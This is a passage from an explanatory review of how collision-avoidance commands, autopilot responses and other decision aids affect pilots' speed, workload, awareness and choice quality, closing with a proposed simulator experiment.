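Pilots also resist commands that contradict the flight's current plan. Londner and Moss found that crews were less likely to respond when an advisory required them to reverse a climb or descent. On parallel approaches, only 7% responded to such advisories. Almost all of these were commands to climb, which would have meant abandoning a landing, often with the other aircraft in sight.

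Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, studied airline pilots in a simulator with a controller and busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, and encouraged them to use their best judgement. The pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, so many of the lapses must have been brief. Training helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes training in which TCAS and the controller gave conflicting information, as at Überlingen, and reports that it increased compliance in those situations.

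Pilots are sometimes right not to follow an advisory. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of survey results, estimates that pilots might have had legitimate reasons for about 38% of the cases in which they did not comply, such as when the advisory was false or ended before they could respond.

NASA found other examples when it tested ACAS Xr, a new collision-avoidance system for helicopters and similar aircraft. *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023) reports that pilots often stopped a commanded descent early because they felt too close to the ground. In two approaches, pilots obeyed a "level off" command and still had a near collision, which a compliance rate would count as a success. NASA describes such commands as ineffective when the other aircraft is already at the same altitude.

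### Letting the autopilot obey

Airbus has developed a system in which the autopilot flies the resolution advisory. This gives TCAS the authority to act unless the pilot disconnects the system. SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2011 *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* models what would happen if all aircraft with TCAS had this function.

The study's main measure is the risk ratio, the risk of a near collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. The ratio was 32.3% when pilots flew the advisories by hand, with 20% of them not responding. The next table gives the results for automatic responses with normal acceleration.

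| Delay before the autopilot responds | Same pilots still refuse advisories | Every aircraft follows its advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The report recommends a delay of four seconds or less because the risk falls even if the same pilots keep refusing. At five seconds the risk rises slightly, because the model applies the same delay to changed advisories, which pilots are supposed to answer in 2.5 seconds. But most of the benefit comes from compliance. With a four-second delay, the automation lowers the ratio by only 1.4 percentage points if the same pilots refuse, and by almost 20 points if none refuse.

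Some pilots would probably turn the automation off. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climb" advisories, which take the aircraft up through the other aircraft's altitude. In a study described in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014), pilots let the autopilot fly the advisory in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and conflicted with the controller's instructions, much the same situations in which pilots had resisted commands before.

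The automation also created work after the conflict. Pilots had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using and which speed or altitude the controller had assigned, because the automatic manoeuvre had in effect erased those settings.

A fast autopilot could also let TCAS wait longer before issuing a command. The SESAR study tested advisories issued three seconds later, with the autopilot responding after two seconds. Fewer aircraft received advisories, so crews would get fewer unnecessary ones, but some of the other automatic designs were slightly safer.

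### Suggestions at 90 seconds, commands at 30

About 90 seconds before closest approach, ACAS Xr, the system that NASA tested, can display bands marking headings, speeds and vertical speeds to avoid. Pilots then manoeuvre as they see fit. If the conflict remains with about 30 seconds left, the system commands a turn, a climb or descent, or both. This sequence is consistent with the break-even calculation, in which commands help most when pilots have little time to choose.

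Six pilots flew a motion simulator with this two-step mode and with a mode that, like today's TCAS, gave a traffic advisory and then a command. Each mode was tested in 60 encounters in cruise and 60 in a hover.

| Outcome | Traffic advisory, then command | Suggestions, then command |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise: lost "well clear" | 15 | 1 |
| Cruise: severe loss | 2 | 1 |
| Hover: lost "well clear" | 40 | 12 |
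| Hover: severe loss | 16 | 4 |

With early suggestions, pilots in cruise received only 19 commands in 60 encounters, so they had apparently resolved most conflicts before a command was due. As in the remote-pilot experiments, pilots often manoeuvred in time with bands alone.

The large difference in ordinary losses of "well clear" partly reflects how NASA defined them. An aircraft could lose "well clear" with 35 seconds left, but pilots in the TCAS-like mode were not supposed to manoeuvre until the command came at about 30 seconds. The count of severe losses is a fairer comparison because it has no such time limit. Severe losses differed little in cruise but more in a hover, where pilots needed extra time to pick up speed.

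All six pilots said the bands affected their decisions and made them more aware of the situation. Half still preferred the TCAS-like mode because its display seemed less cluttered. The simulation had perfect traffic data and no air traffic controllers. In controlled airspace, a pilot who sees a suggestion at 90 seconds would often call the controller before turning. The call takes time, and the controller could give a conflicting instruction just before the command arrives.

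## Which designs keep a fast response and an informed pilot?

No design has yet clearly let pilots respond as fast as they do to a command while understanding the situation as well as if they had worked out the answer themselves. The most encouraging result is that showing pilots the computer's confidence level in its advice reduced stalls in simulated icing. Displaying the limits of safe action and helping pilots plan before an emergency look promising, but the experiments are small. Results have been mixed for explanations and for automation that adapts to the pilot.

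In the night-time traffic conflict, the five designs might work like this:

- Reasons: the command "descend" comes with a short explanation, such as "traffic will pass above".
- Confidence: a figure beside the command shows that the computer is 60% sure, down from 90% a few seconds ago.
- Limits: a red band covers the unsafe rates of climb and descent, as in suggestive guidance.
- Support for the pilot's own reasoning: before there is any conflict, the display marks weather and traffic that would rule out a climb or descent, so the pilot already has an escape in mind.
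- Adaptive authority: the computer only makes suggestions while the pilot has attention to spare, and takes over some tasks when the pilot is overloaded.

### Reasons shown with a command

When the computer gives a reason for a command, the pilot can check it. If the explanation is "traffic will pass above" but the other aircraft has levelled off below, the pilot has grounds to doubt the command. However, reading takes time, and the computer can only give reasons based on facts it has. In the invented diversion, "shortest flight, good runway, good weather" would accurately explain the choice of airport A but leave out the fire engines.

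Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues gave airline pilots the Hamburg scenario. The version with recommendations also marked each criterion that an airport failed or barely met, and let pilots edit the criteria and see how the ranking changed. Most pilots who used it still overlooked the traffic at Hanover. Some pilots in the study relaxed the criteria until the computer recommended the airport they already preferred, then took this as confirmation. The one pilot who could not get the computer to recommend the preferred airport thought further about the decision, which was probably more useful.

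The US Army study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of explanation. On a desktop simulator, 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system either suggested automating a task or automated it without asking. In half the trials, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds and let pilots adjust how the system made its decisions. In the other half, pilots saw only the automation switches.

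Vogl and colleagues' averages support only a small part of their conclusion that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness. They recommend hiding the panel by default.

| Average | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload rating | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
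| Understanding, from SAGAT questions (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Prediction, from SAGAT questions (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Every difference except the one in workload ratings was statistically significant. Understanding was worse with the panel, but prediction, multitasking and responses to the lights were better. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which may be why the conclusion is backwards.

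The experiment is therefore poor evidence for hiding explanations. It is also only indirect evidence about commands, because the panel explained why the system proposed to take over a task, not why one manoeuvre was better than another.

### The system's confidence

Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment showed how much harm wrong advice can do. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether pilots could learn when to distrust such advice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a computer that helped them detect and handle icing. All of them knew how reliable the computer was overall, and half also saw its current confidence, which it updated continually.

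Pilots who saw the computer's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They also estimated the computer's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Because the two kinds of stall need opposite recoveries, a pilot who is ready to reverse can follow a command immediately and still recover if it was wrong, which comes close to combining a fast response with an informed pilot.

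In the earlier example of a command that was 91% reliable, losses in unfamiliar situations cut the average gain to 12 feet. Suppose the computer shows low confidence in every unfamiliar situation, and the pilot then ignores the command and does as well as with a status message. That leaves only the 90-foot gain in familiar situations, which made up 80% of the total, so the average rises to

0.8 × 90 = 72 feet.

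If the computer wrongly shows high confidence in half of the unfamiliar situations, the pilot follows the command in those, at an average loss of 300 feet. The overall gain then falls to 42 feet. Zhang and colleagues note that confidence displays have repeatedly improved how people rely on AI, but that a model can report high confidence when it is wrong.

High confidence also does little to ensure that an option is good when the computer lacks a relevant fact. The computer could be 99% sure that airport A has the highest score, and be right, even if another airport is a better place to land.

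### Limits on safe action

At Delft University of Technology, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2021) compared giving pilots advice with showing them limits, in *Design and Evaluation of a Constraint-Based Head-Up Display for Helicopter Obstacle Avoidance*. Twelve helicopter pilots flew a simulator along a pipeline at 60 knots, 30 feet above the ground. They had to clear lines of 80-foot trees by at least 10 feet. A basic display, projected over the outside view, drew a red outline around each obstacle.

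Both kinds of guidance used the steepest climb the helicopter could manage. Its steady climb angle depends on how much power it has to spare:

tan(steady angle) = spare power / (mass × gravity × forward speed).

At 60 knots this comes to 19.5 degrees, but the helicopter can't climb that steeply at once. Over a distance of 120 metres, it covers 24.7 metres while the pilot reacts and loses the equivalent of another 60.8 metres while it turns upward. The angle it can achieve over the whole distance is therefore much smaller:

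tan(effective angle) = tan(19.5°) × (120 − 24.7 − 60.8) / 120,

or about 5.8 degrees.

The advisory display compared this angle with the top of the obstacle. A bar filled up as the trees approached, became an arrow when it was time to climb, and changed to a cross if the helicopter was going too fast to clear them. The limits display drew the effective angle over the outside view. If the trees rose above the mark, the pilot had to slow down.

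In some encounters, the system detected the trees at 50 metres instead of 300, and the advisory display could not give advice until then. The limits display did not use obstacle data, so it still showed how steeply the helicopter could climb. Afterwards, the pilots rated their confidence in using each display from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

| Situation | Basic display | With advice | With limits |
|---|---|---|---|
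| Overall | 6.08 | 5.83 | 4.92 |
| Normal | – | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Late detection | – | 4.42 | 4.92 |

Pilots preferred advice in normal situations and slightly preferred limits when detection was late. This change in preference was statistically significant and came almost entirely from pilots losing confidence in the advice. Overall, pilots felt most confident without either kind of guidance, although these differences could be due to chance.

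The displays made no significant difference to workload, self-rated awareness, flying accuracy or average clearance. When detection was late, pilots with the basic display cleared the trees by less than 10 feet in 17% of encounters in good visibility and 19% in poor visibility. The lowest rate in good visibility was 8%, with the limits display, and the lowest in poor visibility was 10%, with the advice display. Each combination of display and visibility had about 48 late-detection encounters, so the 8% rate represents only four of them.

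Friesen's team also acknowledges that the failures became predictable. Pilots knew that late detection would happen, had practised it, and could always escape the same way. In a harder test, the limit itself would be wrong, for example because the helicopter was heavier than the computer assumed. That error would mislead pilots with either display.

### Support for the pilot's own reasoning

Many airlines teach pilots to establish the facts, list the options, and weigh risks and benefits before deciding. An airport recommendation comes at the last step, the decision. Zhang and colleagues also tested continuous support, which helps with the earlier steps.

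During normal flight, their display listed the surrounding airports and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway. When an emergency occurred, the pilot selected its type and the highlights changed to match it. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might not matter normally but could be critical after an engine failure. The display did not recommend an airport. A combined version worked the same way in normal flight but recommended airports once an emergency began.

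Continuous support led some pilots to plan ahead. In the heart-attack scenario, five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had prepared before the emergency, compared with two in each of the other scenarios. With the combined version, three pilots used a prepared plan in the heart-attack scenario and none did in the others, so recommendations may interrupt this planning. These counts could be too low because they depend on what pilots said aloud.

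On the other hand, recommendations can serve as a check on a decision the pilot has already made. In the heart-attack scenario, six of the eight pilots with the combined version used them this way, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone.

Zhang and colleagues report that pilots decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. Timing started when the pilot switched the display to emergency mode, so it excluded any earlier planning. The design is meant to move that planning to a quiet part of the flight. But each scenario began only a couple of minutes before the emergency, and pilots might not keep a plan up to date through hours of uneventful cruise.

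The effect on option quality is less encouraging. In the Hamburg scenario, pilots with either version of continuous support overlooked the traffic at Hanover at least as often as those given plain information.

A simpler way to protect the pilot's reasoning is to hide the recommendation until the pilot has made a first choice. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced overreliance, but people disliked it and had no help with their first decision. In a traffic conflict, making that first choice would also use up the seconds that the command is meant to save.

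### Authority that adapts to the pilot

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro et al., 2024) distinguishes adaptable automation, whose level the pilot changes, from adaptive automation, which changes its own level. An adaptive system might respond to the phase of flight, the pilot's performance, or signals such as heart rate and eye movements. It spares an overloaded pilot from having to ask for help, but it also shifts tasks between the pilot and the automation when the pilot has the least attention to follow the change.

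The Army's desktop experiment can't show whether adaptation is worth this risk, because every trial used adaptive automation. It also estimated workload from the tasks on the screen, so a tired pilot and a fresh one would have received the same estimate for the same tasks.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that adjusts its guidance using measurements of the pilot's brain activity. Eight pilots worked through a nine-part preflight checklist in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter while forehead sensors used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. From these readings, software classified the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or at the right level. A language model then selected how much guidance to give and whether to give it as text, speech or a ghostly hand pointing to the next control.

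Pilots carried out every step themselves, so this system adapted its guidance but not its authority. The researchers compared it with the checklist alone and with guidance in a randomly chosen form.

- Working memory was at the right level more often with adaptive guidance than in either comparison.
- Attention did not differ significantly.
- Perception was at the right level more often than with the checklist alone, but random guidance did better still.
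- Pilots made about a third fewer errors with the checklist alone than with adaptive guidance (p = 0.02).
- Completion times did not differ significantly (p = 0.30 against the checklist), although the paper's abstract and conclusion describe adaptive guidance as faster.

The working-memory result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software that assessed the pilots' state also helped to choose the guidance. The guidance moved this measure in the intended direction, but pilots made more errors. Wen and colleagues suggest that pilots may have become complacent. They also found that the language model confused problems of attention with problems of perception, so some of the guidance probably addressed the wrong problem.

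### Asking for consent or acting unless stopped

A system that manages by consent acts only after the pilot approves. One that manages by exception, like the countdown checklist at Cranfield, acts unless the pilot stops it. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared the two in a drone simulator and found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness, though the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

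In the Army experiment's voluntary trials, pilots decided whether to accept each suggested change. In the forced trials, the system made the changes and pilots could not stop them, so the system had more authority than it would under management by exception.

| Average | Voluntary | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload rating | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Radio-task score (higher is better) | 69.2 | 44.3 |
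| Perception, from SAGAT questions (0–1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Understanding, from SAGAT questions (0–1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 13% | 26% |

Voluntary changes did not significantly affect rated workload or prediction. They improved understanding, but pilots perceived the current situation better when changes were forced. One understanding question asked which tasks had been automated, and a pilot who had pressed the switches would find this easier to remember.

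Vogl and colleagues treat less time looking at an automated task as a sign of greater trust. But the automation was designed to score only about 80% on most tasks, so pilots who looked less may also have missed its mistakes.

Consent and exception produce different outcomes mainly when the pilot does not respond. Suppose a pilot fails to answer 5 messages out of 100. For those five, a correct automatic action gains 500 feet of separation compared with doing nothing, and a wrong one loses 500 feet. If the computer is right in 90% of the unanswered cases, acting unless stopped gains an average of

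0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 500 = 400 feet

in each of them, or 20 feet per message overall.

The value of automatic action depends on how reliable the computer is when the pilot does not respond, which may be lower than its usual reliability. On Air France 447, the loss of valid airspeed readings disconnected the autopilot and startled the crew. If a similar fault left the computer right in only 40% of the cases where the pilot did not respond, automatic action would lose an average of 100 feet per case. Pilots might also respond less often once they knew the system would act anyway.

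Management by exception therefore makes most sense when doing nothing is likely to be disastrous and the computer has a source of data that the same fault is unlikely to affect. Consent is better when waiting does little harm, as with most changes of route. Pilots in two experiments have asked for a countdown with a button to start the action early. This would let an attentive pilot act as quickly as under consent, but the computer would still carry out a wrong action if the pilot did not respond.

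### A test that would expose the trade-off

None of the experiments on the five designs scored all four outcomes well. Dashes in the table mark outcomes without a clear result.

| Design | Workload | Response time | Situation awareness | Option quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons (Vogl and colleagues) | Ratings unchanged | – | Understanding worse, prediction better | – |
| Confidence (McGuirl and Sarter) | – | – | Better knowledge of the aid's accuracy | Fewer stalls, more reversals |
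| Limits (Friesen and colleagues) | No significant change | No clear change in when pilots began to climb | No significant change in self-ratings | Fewer low passes than with the basic display when detection was late, but few cases |
| Pilot's own reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | – | Faster when combined with recommendations | Some pilots had a plan ready | No better than plain information |
| Adaptive guidance (Wen and colleagues) | Better for working memory, unchanged for attention | No significant change | – | More errors than with the checklist |

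A better test would show each group of airline pilots only one display, which would be a status message, a plain command, or the new design. All three displays should use the same data, so that a false altitude affects all of them. They should also use the same controls, because loading a manoeuvre into the autopilot saves time whatever guidance the display gives. Pilots should have about 20 seconds for some decisions and at least a minute for others.

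The quality of the advice would vary without warning. In a set of 40 decisions, the mix might be:

| Computer's output | Decisions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the best available action | 34 | Whether the design saves time and work |
| Mediocre: safe, but clearly worse than an action the pilot could find | 3 | Whether pilots still look for alternatives |
| Wrong: dangerous, with contrary evidence on another instrument | 2 | Whether pilots notice and change course |
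| None: the system fails without an alert | 1 | Whether pilots can manage from raw data |

The status-message group would receive equivalent information without a recommended action. Most of the advice has to be correct, or pilots will learn to distrust it within a few minutes. The researchers should not tell pilots about the failures in advance, and should analyse each pilot's first failure separately because later ones will surprise them less.

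To measure speed, researchers need to record the time from the alert to the first control input and the time from the alert to a change in the aircraft's path. For workload, they need a secondary task as well as a rating, to catch short peaks. For awareness, they could freeze some trials and ask pilots where the other aircraft is, what the automation is doing, and which other manoeuvre would be safe. The last question is the most relevant to commands, but researchers rarely ask it. The frozen trials should be separate from the timed ones, so that the questions don't prompt pilots to look for alternatives.

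To score option quality, experts or a simulation would value every available action before the test begins. The score for each decision is then

loss = value of the best available action − value of the chosen action.

If the best manoeuvre would give 600 feet of separation and the pilot chooses one that gives 450, the loss is 150 feet, however quickly the pilot acted. Averaging this loss with response time into one grade would hide the trade-off the test is meant to find.

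If commands do trade the quality of pilots' choices for speed, the command group will respond faster than the status group whether the advice is correct, mediocre or wrong. It will do as well as the status group when the advice is correct, but have larger losses when it is mediocre or wrong. With a successful new design, pilots would respond nearly as fast as the command group when the advice is correct, and lose no more than the status group when it is mediocre or wrong.

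Such a test needs many pilots. Suppose 70% of the status group choose the best option when the advice is mediocre, but only 40% of the command group do. If each pilot makes one decision, the researchers would need about 42 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 260 in each group to show that a new design is no more than ten percentage points worse than a status message. Researchers could run the diversion decisions on desktop simulators, as Zhang's team did, and keep the full-motion simulator for stalls and other emergencies in which pilots need to feel the aircraft.
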